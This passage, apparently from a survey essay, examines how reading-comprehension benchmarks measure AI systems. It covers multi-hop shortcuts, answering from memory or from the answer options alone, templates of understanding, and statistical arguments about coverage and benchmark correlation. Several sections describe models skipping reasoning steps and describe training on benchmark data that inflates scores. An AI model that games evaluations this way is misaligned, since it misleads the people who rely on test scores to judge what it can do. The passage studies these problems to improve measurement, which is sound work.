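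The one-paragraph system would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without steps 2 and 3, close to its scores on the other tests. It would have scored 85.1 if a random split into training and test questions had replaced step 5. Many apparent reasoning skills could therefore have come from memorizing the training questions. The best full system in 2021 scored 49.8, about 28 points below people.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the networks that did the filtering. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the check on the finished questions with newly trained networks, 79.0% of the dependent questions passed, so the new networks could answer about a fifth without the previous step.

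MuSiQue also shows that these guarantees have little to do with coverage. One question asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. To identify the city, a reader has to work out which woman introduced the Louis XVI style at court (Marie Antoinette), who her mother was (Maria Theresa) and where the mother died (Vienna). The answer is 1805. The question uses four facts from a passage of 20 paragraphs, and nobody chose them for their importance to those paragraphs. The filter in step 3 rejected almost three quarters of the candidate second questions, whatever they were about.

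### Whether a model takes the shortcuts that exist

If a question has a shortcut, a correct answer is poor evidence that a system took all the steps, but the shortcut's existence doesn't prove that the system used it. Min and colleagues' students could answer most questions with a paragraph missing, but those who had all ten paragraphs may well have read both of the necessary ones. Further evidence is therefore needed to show whether a system can or can't do multi-hop reasoning.

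A system that does every step should score lower on questions with more steps, while one that skips to the end need not. On MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues' best system, which answers one sub-question at a time, scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions with two, three and four steps. A network that processed everything at once scored about 42 at every length, which suggests that it often bypassed steps. More recently, *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, since replaced by newer models. Using a common method that alternates reasoning and searching, the model scored 70.2, 65.6 and 50.3. A model that takes the steps and sometimes makes a mistake would be expected to show this decline, though longer questions may also be harder in other ways.

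Adding irrelevant documents now seems to do less to make models take every step, or to prevent them from doing so. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering did as well on MuSiQue with many irrelevant documents as with only the necessary ones.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and check whether the answer changes. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna two shortened texts for each claim it had to judge. Both had the same number of sentences, but only one kept the sentences annotators had marked as evidence. Keeping the evidence raised accuracy by 50.0 points on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, and by 17.8 points on claims about clinical trials. The model clearly used the evidence, at least on FEVER.

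The same study found right answers that the remaining text didn't support. In one experiment, a program kept only the sentences that seemed necessary for one FEVER claim, and the model judged other claims from what was left. The model gave the original label (true or false) 25.2 points more often than after random deletion. But the advantage disappeared when Yao and colleagues counted "not enough information" as the right answer wherever the evidence had been deleted. A test that checked only the original labels would have counted the unsupported answers as successful reading.

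Designers can also check the intermediate answers. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with a correct answer for every step, and annotating them took more than 300 hours. Designers can use these answers to find where a model goes wrong, or whether it reached the right final answer despite an earlier mistake. Models also seem to skip steps sometimes. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes research that found "shortcut neurons" inside models, which directly link the first entity in a chain to the last. That research concerns facts that models recall from training, so it doesn't show how often they skip steps when reading a passage.

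#### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that answering correctly when part of an item is missing isn't always a sign of cheating. They tested 12 language models on 1,000 items from each of three multiple-choice tests, both with the question and with only the answer options. With only the options, GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test, while guessing would get about 25%.

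The models' written reasoning suggests how they did it. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. In other cases the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, when a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect what a model does, but these explanations passed three standard checks, including one for whether they mentioned clues the researchers had planted.

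This is a good reply for a science test, because recalling facts and ruling out false statements are among the skills it measures, but it works less well for a reading test. A model that infers the missing question and then answers it without the passage has shown impressive reasoning but not reading comprehension.

Better answer options can remove some shallow strategies. One question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and a model chose the car engine because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked.

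### Answering from memory

Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD because a network without the passage scored only 4.0. Its questions haven't changed since, but today's models learn from huge amounts of text, including Wikipedia. Cohen and colleagues found that a model with three billion parameters answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions without the passages. The same kind of model answered 1.9% after training on text with markers instead of names. The two studies used different measures, but they show that whether a question needs the passage depends on what the reader already knows.

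Larger models tend to store more facts from training. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared three sizes of a small open model on SQuAD. A relevant passage multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest, 3.2 for the middle one and 2.6 for the largest, because the larger models already did better without one.

Newer tests have the same problem to different degrees. In *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without the document, models could answer questions about well-known public facts, such as the 2030 date for malaria targets, but not questions about details specific to a document. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) proposes reporting how much scores rise when readers receive the text, instead of only the score with the text. For *MGAL*, that rise is 0.42.

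Giving models the full passage can raise their scores only slightly, even when those scores are low. On *LongSocialBench*, a test about online discussions, 18 current models averaged 43.9%. They averaged 35.4% when given only a discussion's title or first post. *LongSocialBench* (2026) concludes that the topic alone is insufficient, but the gap is only 8.5 points, so the replies leave much of the score unexplained. The gap is approximate because the lower figure comes from only some of the questions.

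How much a model appears to remember depends on whether it may decline to answer. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without any documents got none of the questions based on HotpotQA right when it could decline, but 67% when it had to guess. A check that allows models to decline will therefore miss questions they could have answered. *RECON* (2026) used such a check with three models and removed the 190 of its 1,604 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. This probably underestimates the share that models could answer from memory. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a stricter method, which tells models to guess and then separates lucky guesses from memorised answers. It estimates that chance alone would produce correct answers to about 3% of its questions.

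Memory can also affect answers when the model is given the passage. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected later edits of the Wikipedia passages in six tests and kept only versions that still contained the answer. They also removed every question that the model could answer without a passage. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one small model's accuracy fell from 71.1% for passages that closely resembled its training text to 12.5% for those that resembled it least. People's scores showed no consistent decline.

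A score of 12.5% is far worse than tossing a coin, and the filtering may explain why. It left only questions that the model had answered wrongly without the passage, so if the model fell back on memory when the wording was unfamiliar, it would nearly always be wrong again. Wu and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and much larger ones may depend less on familiar wording.

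Test designers can make remembered facts useless by renaming the entities, as in the study of the knowledge advantage gap. They can also use texts that are too recent for the model to have learned from. *OKBench* (2025) uses a program to generate questions from the latest news, and people who tried to answer before reading the article got only 10% right. Designers have to replace such a test regularly as new models learn from that news.

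The third remedy, filtering, can severely reduce coverage. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write questions about 103 novels from extracts and from plot summaries on Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart. It then removed every question that any of four leading models of 2025 could answer without the book. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 survived all the filters, and this one removed the most. Afterwards, no model scored above 11.7% without the books, so the remaining questions require them. But models are most likely to remember a novel's most famous events, so the filter probably removes questions about those first. A test on *Jane Eyre* built this way would be unlikely to ask who lives in the attic, although anyone who has understood the book can answer that.

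## Deciding first what a reader should understand

A test on *Jane Eyre* would keep its question about the attic if the designers first listed what a reader of the novel should know. Dunietz and colleagues recommend choosing a kind of text, deciding what people need to understand about it, and only then writing questions. They call the list a template of understanding, a fixed set of question types that an annotator fills in with the people, things and events of each text. The template is meant as a minimum, so a reader who can answer everything in it may still have missed something.

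### Four kinds of question about a story

Their first template is for short stories, partly because psychology offers guidance on what to include. Its four parts come from 1990s research by Arthur Graesser, Rolf Zwaan and others on what people keep track of as they read a story, and match four of the five dimensions on Zwaan's list.

| Part | What a reader should know | Sample answers for Ana and Tom |
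|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where everyone and everything is throughout the story | The contract is in the office until Ana leaves, then in a café. |
| Temporal | What happens, in what order, and how long each state lasts | The heating fails before noon. The door is unlocked until Tom locks it. |
| Causal | How events and states bring about other events and states | Ana can't get in that evening without a key, because Tom locked the door. |
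| Motivational | How beliefs, wishes and feelings lead people to act | Ana leaves because she would rather be warm than cold. |

The template has no separate part for the fifth dimension, the people and things involved. Dunietz and colleagues expect a reader to need that information to answer the other questions. An annotator might therefore mention that Tom is Ana's colleague (proposition 7) only to explain why he has a key. The other 19 propositions fit the template directly or serve as background for an explanation, so a patient annotator could cover all 20.

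The template also reveals facts that are missing from the list of 20. If Tom locked the door, it was presumably unlocked when he arrived, so Ana had left it unlocked. Adding this fact would slightly lower most of the percentages calculated for the passage so far.

The template leaves out a story's message, its resemblance to other stories and most questions about numbers, although a reader who knows every event can usually count the events.

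### Why Ana left rather than stayed

Annotators apply the template by writing the answers in plain English, which produces a record of understanding. Places and times are fairly simple to write down, but people accept many different answers to a "why" question. Dunietz and colleagues therefore treat each "why" question as a contrast. "Why did Ana leave?" means "Why did Ana leave rather than stay?", and the answer is a chain that follows both possibilities step by step.

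| Step | If Ana leaves | If Ana stays | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She will be in a café. | She will be in the office. | Going to a place results in being there. |
| 2 | She will be warm. | She will be cold. | The heating has failed. An unheated office gets cold, and cafés are usually heated. |
| 3 | She prefers this. | She wants to avoid this. | Most people would rather be warm than cold. |

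This chain explains an action, so it ends in a preference. A chain for a physical cause ends in an event, such as the heating failure that made the office get cold rather than stay warm. The annotator explains each link in turn until only general knowledge is left. The last column therefore contains facts that hardly anyone would think to ask about, such as proposition 17, that an unheated office gets cold.

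Stating the contrast also shows which questions a reader can answer from the passage. The passage explains why Ana left rather than stayed, but not why she went to a café rather than home.

### Merging the records of several annotators

Two annotators can write different chains that are both right. One might stop at the preference for warmth, while another adds that it is hard to type with cold hands. To combine them, Dunietz and colleagues suggest a method from research on summaries. Someone splits the records into small pieces of content, called nuggets, and weights each nugget by the number of annotators who included it. The weights could then replace the plain count in the coverage formula:

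weighted coverage = total weight of the tested nuggets / total weight of all nuggets

If five annotators wrote that Tom has the key and two wrote that the office is in Lisbon, a question about the key would have a weight of five and a question about the office's location would have a weight of two.

In Dunietz and colleagues' pilot study, five annotators tried successive versions of the guidelines on 12 stories and sometimes left out general rules that seemed self-evident. Obvious facts would then get low weights, even though the template is meant partly to make sure that tests include them.

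In other respects the annotators agreed fairly well:

- **Places:** Agreement improved when they drew each scene before describing it, which seemed to help them notice unstated facts. A sketch of Tom locking the door would force an annotator to decide which side of it he was on.
- **Times:** They generally agreed on the events and their order, but not on which unstated events to include.
- **Causes and motives:** They gave similar causes and appealed to similar general rules. They divided the chains into links differently, and sometimes disagreed about which contrasts needed explaining.

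These are impressions from a pilot, with no agreement scores, so they don't show how closely two finished records would match.

### An experiment with two stories

To find out whether a system could answer such questions, Dunietz and colleagues took two stories from RACE, a collection of English reading tests for Chinese school students. In one story, Mr. Green is driving at night and asks an old man the way to the Sun Hotel. The man offers to show him, gets into the car and directs him twelve miles to a small house, which is the old man's home. The hotel is nine miles back.

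RACE has five questions about this story of roughly 150 words. Dunietz and colleagues wrote a record for each story and then a question for every statement in the record, about 100 per story. In RACE, the answer to why Mr. Green stopped his car is that he saw an old man. The new questions also cover why he wanted to talk to the man, what he hoped to find out, and why somebody standing by the road might know the way. RACE's questions aren't superficial, since one requires the reader to work out that the old man wanted to get home, but they skip most of the steps leading to that conclusion.

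The 201 questions were in 98 groups of two or more, and the questions in each group tested the same information in different words. For example, one pair had a question about what happened when the two men drove together (they came to a small house) and another about how the old man's directions turned out (they led to where he wanted to go). A group counted as right only if every answer in it was right.

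The system was XLNet, a 2019 language model further trained on RACE. Two colleagues without technical degrees provided the human scores.

| | XLNet | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Questions on places and times | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Questions on causes and motives | 38% | 97% | 13% |
| Whole groups | 20% | 93% | 4% |

XLNet had scored almost 82% on RACE's own questions. Its 37% here amounts to about 74 right answers, but only about 40 of them were in groups that it got entirely right. For nearly half of its right answers, it got another wording of the same question wrong, which is good evidence that those answers didn't reflect knowledge of the facts.

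The fall from 82% to 37% is harder to interpret. Most of the wrong options were meant to trip up a system that matches words, for example by repeating phrases from the passage. XLNet had also been trained on questions with four options, and when a question had more, it had to pick from several sets in a row. The lower score therefore reflects a harder format as well as more thorough questions. The experiment used only two stories, one model, and questions written by the people who proposed the template. It shows that a good RACE score could hide large gaps, but not how large those gaps usually were.

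### How newer models do

This result is only weak evidence about current models. Researchers have tested newer ones on similar questions, though apparently not on these 201. In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) gave GPT-4 a medical test designed to detect comprehension problems after brain damage. Its stories are about 200 words long, and each has eight yes-or-no questions, two each on stated main ideas, implied main ideas, stated details and implied details. The test isn't public, so it probably wasn't in GPT-4's training data.

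GPT-4 answered 82 of 88 questions correctly. To the other six, it replied that the story didn't say, and five of those were about implied details. Counting these replies as half right gives 97%, compared with 93% for 40 adults without brain damage. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the stories were easy for both. Still, a model from 2023 could already match people on implied information in short stories, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger.

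Strict scoring can still produce very low figures. On *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests whether models that process images as well as text understand characters' motives, the best model got every question about a story right in only 0.80% of cases. But all-or-nothing scores fall quickly as the number of questions grows. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, with random mistakes, would get all ten questions about a story right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). This affected XLNet's group score less because most groups had just two questions.

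### FairytaleQA

Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, used a fixed list of seven question types on a much larger scale. The types come from earlier research on how children understand stories. For FairytaleQA, five annotators with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science wrote 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales, and each question belongs to one of the types.

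| Type | Share of questions | What it might ask about Ana and Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 31.6% | What did Tom do at the office? |
| Causal relationship | 27.8% | Why did Ana leave? |
| Character | 11.1% | Who locked the door? |
| Feeling | 9.7% | How did Ana feel in the unheated office? |
| Outcome | 9.3% | What happened after Tom locked the door? |
| Setting | 6.0% | Where is the office? |
| Prediction | 4.6% | What will Tom do now that Ana has asked for the key? |

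More than a quarter of the questions are about causes, which cloze and knowledge-graph questions rarely cover. The list guarantees variety across the collection, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of each story. Xu and colleagues let the annotators decide how many questions to write, to avoid pointless ones. Story sections average about 150 words and 2.9 questions, though some have no questions and one has 18. For three quarters of the questions, the answer appears directly in the text.

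Xu and colleagues also gave 120 young children 11 questions about one story. The results were consistent (a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), and the children's scores correlated at 0.76 with scores on a picture vocabulary test. This is evidence that the questions measure something stable, but as with the cloze tests, the scores may partly reflect general command of the language.

In 2022 the best network trailed people most on questions about causes, outcomes and predictions. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 89% of FairytaleQA questions correctly, as judged by another language model. A search program found the passages given to the models, so some mistakes may come from the search. With the least successful search method, GPT-5.5 scored 67% or lower.

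### What "complete coverage" can mean

A generator can write questions from a list of types without human writers. In *Question Generation for Reading Comprehension Assessment* (2022), Ghanem, Lutz Coleman and colleagues trained a model to write questions for a chosen comprehension skill. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) describes a generator that lets the user choose a difficulty level and one of FairytaleQA's question types. Choosing the type does not determine which event the question will be about.

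The generator for early readers by Yang and colleagues also produces several types of question, and it is the one said to ensure complete coverage. As is usual, it prompts a language model with chunks of the material, but it adds a summary of the whole text, a list of question types and an instruction about the child's level. The model writes some questions from a single chunk and others from several. Yang and colleagues don't define complete coverage, but the design suggests it might mean that every chunk is used, so that no part of the material is skipped.

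That is a weak kind of completeness, because the model still chooses what to ask about within each chunk. The passage about Ana and Tom would fit into one chunk, so a single question about the heating would be enough to count it as covered.

A template allows a stricter definition of completeness, in which the test applies every question type to everything in the story. The passage has about eight people, places and objects (Ana, Tom, the office, the café, the heating, the contract, the door and the key) and seven events. Asking where each of the eight was, and when and why each of the seven events happened, takes at least 22 questions. The test is complete when every question has an answer, even if that answer is "not stated".

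*ILM* (2026), a storytelling tool for children, takes a step towards this. When it prompts Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash for a question, it includes the questions already asked about the same passage. This should reduce repetition, but the prompt has no list of what remains to be asked. The prompt also requires that the question be answerable from the source alone, which probably discourages questions about background knowledge.

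### Automating the record

Writing a question for every statement in a record takes far more work than writing five questions about a story. A language model could do much of that work if it could write the record reliably.

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if one event in a short story caused another. The model often went wrong when the story told events in reverse order or contradicted common knowledge, for example by having lack of sleep make someone happier. It did much better when it first wrote out the whole chain of causes and the researchers took the answers from that chain. When the model instead answered from both the story and its chain, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared. This supports writing a record first and taking the answer key from it. But the stories stated their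 causes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can supply causes that a passage leaves out.

Language models already list and weight facts to grade answers to search queries. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a method in which a model lists the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain and labels each one "vital" or "okay". In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), GPT-4o listed up to 30 nuggets per query, and a program kept the 20 most important, occasionally removing vital ones. A reading test has no query to determine what is vital, so the model would need another standard, such as how many later events depend on a fact.

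*STAGE* (2026), a test on 151 film screenplays, is the fullest attempt to build the record first. It uses language models to extract events, group them into episodes and connect the episodes into storylines. The record also tracks what each main character has seen, been told and worked out at each point, and what they don't know. The template for short stories includes beliefs only where they explain an action, but a *STAGE*-style record would also note that Ana, in her café at one o'clock, doesn't know that Tom is locking the door.

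In a pilot with five screenplays, using the record raised the share of questions with accurate, supported answers from 62.5% to 94.2%. The evidence for a question spanned 46.5% of the screenplay on average, up from 9.2%. A question with a wide span can still cover little of the screenplay, since it may connect the opening with the ending and test nothing in between. The finished test has 5,010 questions, or about 33 for a screenplay of some 30,000 words, and each question must draw on more than one scene. The test may therefore omit a major event that takes place and has its effect within one scene, even though the record contains it.

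In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, the best systems answered about 70% of the *STAGE* questions correctly, compared with 89% on fairy tales. Again, the models had to find the relevant parts of the text first.

### How long the list should be

Designers also have to decide what belongs in the template. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists 50 aspects of understanding a story, including events, places, motives, the narrator's point of view, figurative language, suspense, the moral and the author's purpose. Hamilton and colleagues reviewed 78 existing tests and estimate that these cover about 27% of the list. That figure counts every aspect equally, though they acknowledge that nobody has established how much each one matters for comprehension.

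They also classify causes and motives as matters on which readers can reasonably differ, which is a problem for an answer key with one correct chain. Dunietz and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, suggesting that judges could compare two systems' written answers and choose the better one without an answer key. A judge could then accept two different explanations of why Ana wanted the key.

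### Templates for news and explanatory texts

What a template should contain depends on how people will use the text. Dunietz and colleagues give the example of a doctor's note about a breast cancer patient who stopped and restarted a drug. A later doctor needs to know that she stopped because of side effects, since a lapsed prescription would call for a different response. A company recruiting for a drug trial might care more about how often she had tried it.

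News reports are mostly stories, so the four parts would still apply, but readers also need to know where each claim comes from. In another of Dunietz and colleagues' examples, a hunter injured on private land says he didn't see the boundary sign. A reader who remembers only that he didn't see it has turned a claim into a fact. Explanatory texts need more changes, because many have no characters or plot. Templates for the two might add questions like these:

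| Kind of text | What a reader should know | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| News | Who is the source of each claim | Who says that the heating failed? |
| News | What is new and what is background | Had the heating failed before this week? |
| News | Who is affected, and what may happen next | When can the staff return? |
| Explanatory | What something is and how its parts work together | How does a boiler heat a building? |
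| Explanatory | Under what conditions a statement holds | When does a boiler shut itself off? |
| Explanatory | What evidence supports a general claim | How do engineers know which fault is most common? |

Psychology is less helpful for explanatory texts. Dunietz and colleagues cite research showing that people draw more inferences from stories than from explanations, so observing ordinary readers may reveal less about what an explanation implies. Designers would have to rely more on what readers need to do after reading. For a repair manual, they might ask whether a reader could get the heating in Ana's office working again.

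## Whether narrow coverage can still measure comprehension

A generated test costs far less than a test with a question for every statement in a record, so designers need to know whether the cheaper test is good enough. Dunietz and colleagues argue that existing ones are not, at least as measures of comprehension. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. People build reading tests in order to get useful applications, so a comprehension score should rest on a principled body of content, chosen for what readers need to know.
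2. A generator can test only the content it can reach.
3. The designers of existing generators set that reach by convenience or by a wish for hard questions.
4. Success on the content a generator reaches doesn't guarantee success on the rest.

The second premise is true almost by definition, and the earlier generators support the third. News articles came with summaries full of names, databases of facts were ready to use, and multi-hop questions appealed to designers because systems did badly on them. Dunietz and colleagues compare this approach to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym.

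They write that an algorithm could in principle aim at important content, and they describe their own method as a question generator that people run by hand. Of the generated tests they review, they consider bAbI's tasks on time, position, size, routes and motives the closest to what they want.

### Every test is a sample

Someone could object that a generated test is a sample like any other, since no test includes every possible question. A driving test, for example, covers one route through one town, and people still accept the result.

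But a sample represents only what it could have included. Suppose a generator can reach a share c of a passage's content, and a system scores s on that share and u on the rest. If every proposition counts equally, then

score on all the content = cs + (1 − c)u

Suppose a test covers a fraction c of a text's content, and a reader scores s on that fraction. The test doesn't measure u, the reader's score on the rest, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The reader's score on all the content is therefore between cs and cs + 1 − c. If c is 0.2 and s is 0.95, that is between 19% and 99%.

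The table applies the same formula to the passage about Ana and Tom, for a system that correctly answers 95% of the questions the generator can produce.

| Generator | Reachable share | Lowest possible score on everything | Highest possible score on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" questions | 15% | 14% | 99% |
| Graph of plain triples | 35% | 33% | 98% |
| Every fifth word deleted | 55% | 52% | 97% |
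| Simulated world with times, places and causes | 80% | 76% | 96% |

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − c, so more items from the same generator can't narrow it. A million items would measure s very precisely without providing any information about u. In contrast, if a system answers 95 of 100 questions drawn at random from all the content, its true score is probably within about four points of 95%. (The margin would be about ten points if it answered half of them.)

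A designer could also keep the generator and add a few questions about content it can't cover. Suppose 50 random questions about the other 80% of the content give a score of 60%. The estimate for all the content is then 67%, give or take about 11 points, which is far more informative than a range from 19% to 99%. Either way, someone has to list the content before sampling from it at random.

A low score is also less informative than it seems. If c and s are both 0.2, the score on all the content lies between 4% and 84%. The system has missed at least 16% of the content, but the test can't show whether it has missed much more.

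#### Other tests don't sample at random either

People who write questions by hand can ask about any content, but they don't choose it at random. Dunietz and colleagues also criticise these tests, because people tend to ask about what interests them. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their items. They give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger ones.

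The mix of items can also change which model looks best. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled 1,000-item tests using four sampling methods. The choice of method shifted scores, reversed the order of some pairs of models and changed which model a user would select.

Gaps can occur even within one narrow skill. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for about 70,000 existing test items. In searches for items on writing a function, a language model judged 86.7% of the results relevant for the programming language Python but only 10.0% for Go. Narrow coverage is therefore a common fault, but that doesn't make it harmless in a generated test, because similar ranges in other tests don't reduce the range from 19% to 99%.

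### Whether a narrow test predicts a broad one

The formula allows u to take any value, but in practice it may be close to s. Systems that do well on one kind of question often do well on others. If this correlation is strong enough, a narrow test can substitute for a broad one.

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how similarly reading tests rank methods for building question-answering systems. They trained and tested 20 methods, published between 2016 and 2020, separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, and treated values above 0.8 as high.

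| Test | Who or what wrote the questions | Agreement with SQuAD's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | People | 0.92 |
| DROP | People | 0.77 |
| Children's Book Test, names and common nouns | Generator | 0.85 and 0.88 |
| LAMBADA | Generator | 0.85 |
| CNN | Generator | 0.82 |
| ReCoRD | Generator | 0.79 |

By this measure, questions made by hiding a word in a children's story ranked the methods about as well as questions written by paid workers. Liu and colleagues had to drop the lists of answer options, which made these versions harder than the originals.

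ReCoRD's lower figure comes partly from its filter, which removed every question that one network could answer. ReCoRD's ranking agreed little with SQuAD's among methods weaker than that network, but well among stronger ones. Rankings on the bAbI tasks agreed poorly with those on the human-written tests because most methods scored either nearly perfectly or no better than chance on bAbI.

#### A test with nothing to understand

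Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that such agreement doesn't prove a test measures comprehension. They generated passages of 150 random words, containing phrases such as "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship". For each question, the program copied a few neighbouring words, blanked one out, replaced some of the others with related words and shuffled them slightly. The passages had no meaning to comprehend, yet the test's ranking of methods without pre-training on large amounts of text agreed closely with SQuAD's.

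The agreement disappeared for pre-trained methods. On another artificial test, it was high for methods with and without pre-training. The passages in that test are strings of 50 Wikidata triples, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". Answering requires recognising different names for the same thing and using background knowledge, such as the fact that NASA is a space agency. This is closer to reading, but the passages still have no story, argument or explanation.

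Two tests can rank systems in the same order because both reward the same partial skill, such as matching similar words. Rankings also don't show how well each system did. Suppose three systems score 95%, 90% and 85% on questions about names, and 40%, 35% and 30% on questions about causes. The rankings are identical, but even the best system gets most of the questions about causes wrong.

The results also describe methods that were retrained for each test, rather than finished systems. Liu and colleagues note that a system trained only on SQuAD does badly on other benchmarks. XLNet's lower score on the template's questions than on RACE's may be a similar case.

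#### Correlations among language models

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from broader sets of tests. *HELMET* (2024) compared simple artificial tasks with realistic ones, using 35 models and long documents. In the best-known artificial task, a model has to find one sentence planted among unrelated essays. None of the artificial tasks had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones, though those with distracting sentences around the target correlated more strongly than the plain version.

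Whether a correlation of 0.8 is low depends on the comparison. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined twelve current benchmarks for tasks as different as scientific coding, following instructions, finding information in long texts and simulated professional work. Across 96 models and settings, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The comparison is rough because *HELMET* used different models, but it suggests that a correlation near 0.8 may show little more than that models good at one kind of task tend to be good at most others.

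Zhu also found that the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Two tests can correlate across old and new models simply because newer models are better at both. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove much of this effect.

Zhu used two methods to find out whether the four benchmarks on professional work measure something separate:

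- The *structural* test checks whether these four share a factor of their own once the general one is accounted for. They did not.
- The *predictive* test hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81%.

The three-factor description did better only with the best-fitting type of statistical model, and did worse with another type. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which of the two tests it passed.

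The same kind of comparison could settle much of the dispute about reading. A researcher could give many models both a set of generated tests and a template test, then check how well the generated scores predict the template scores. If the prediction were nearly perfect among models of the same age, the generated tests would be enough for choosing between models. No such comparison has turned up, so the correlation between s and u for today's models is unknown.

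#### What training for the test does to the correlation

Correlations also depend on how the models were trained. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use knowledge of a test's task when they train a model. The model never sees the actual test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it distorts comparisons with models that were trained less on the task.

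The effect can be large. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that was trained on the training sets of several benchmarks and on the test prompts. It scored higher on the middle-school part of RACE (55.8%) than a model 50 times its size that had no such training, although the small model was very unlikely to be the better reader.

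Benchmarks rank models more consistently when every model gets the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without that training, even benchmarks of similar skills gave contradictory rankings. Liu and colleagues also trained every method on each test, which probably helps to explain the high agreement they found.

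Equal preparation also has limits. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that results on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the researchers' choice of training set.

Generated tests are especially prone to this problem because the program that generates the test can also generate any amount of practice material. A generated test can therefore be good for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but it is much less reliable for comparing finished models that were given different amounts of practice. Neither comparison shows how much of a passage a model has understood.

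### Difficulty and the number of steps

Dunietz and colleagues write about multi-hop questions that "whether each proposition takes zero inference steps or seven is immaterial". They mean that applications need particular facts, however a system arrives at them. A fact doesn't become more important because it is harder to work out. For example, someone who wants the signed contract has to know that Ana took it to a café, which the passage states, while someone who wants to get into the office has to know that Tom has the key, which has to be inferred.

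Designers of multi-hop tests can reply that the number of steps shows where a system goes wrong. Dunietz and colleagues accept measures of difficult reasoning for analysing errors, but not as the main score.

The number of steps doesn't affect whether a fact belongs in the test, but their remark overlooks that it does affect how well a score on some facts predicts performance on others. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, it will get a seven-step chain right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), so a test of stated facts would badly overestimate its grasp of implied ones. A designer who chooses content first still needs to record how many steps each question takes and report the results separately for each number of steps.

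A second reason to select difficult questions is that when every system answers nearly all the easy ones, only the hard ones can show which system is better. Suppose a passage has 100 facts, of which one system knows 90 and another 85. If a designer drops the 80 easiest facts, which both systems know, the first system scores 50% on the remaining 20 and the second scores 25%. The gap between them grows from five points to 25.

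That makes the better system easier to identify, but neither 50% nor 25% measures how much of the passage the system understood. The filters used to build ReCoRD and MRCEval have this effect. A designer who needs to know both which system is better and how much each one understood can keep all the questions and report scores on the hard ones separately.

Questions can also be difficult for reasons other than reading. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which some models have trouble producing. They recommend examining wrong answers to see whether they come from a lack of the ability the benchmark is named for or from something else. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question might come from misreading a sentence, choosing the wrong document or losing track of a long chain, and only the first is clearly a failure to understand the text.

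### Who decides what is principled

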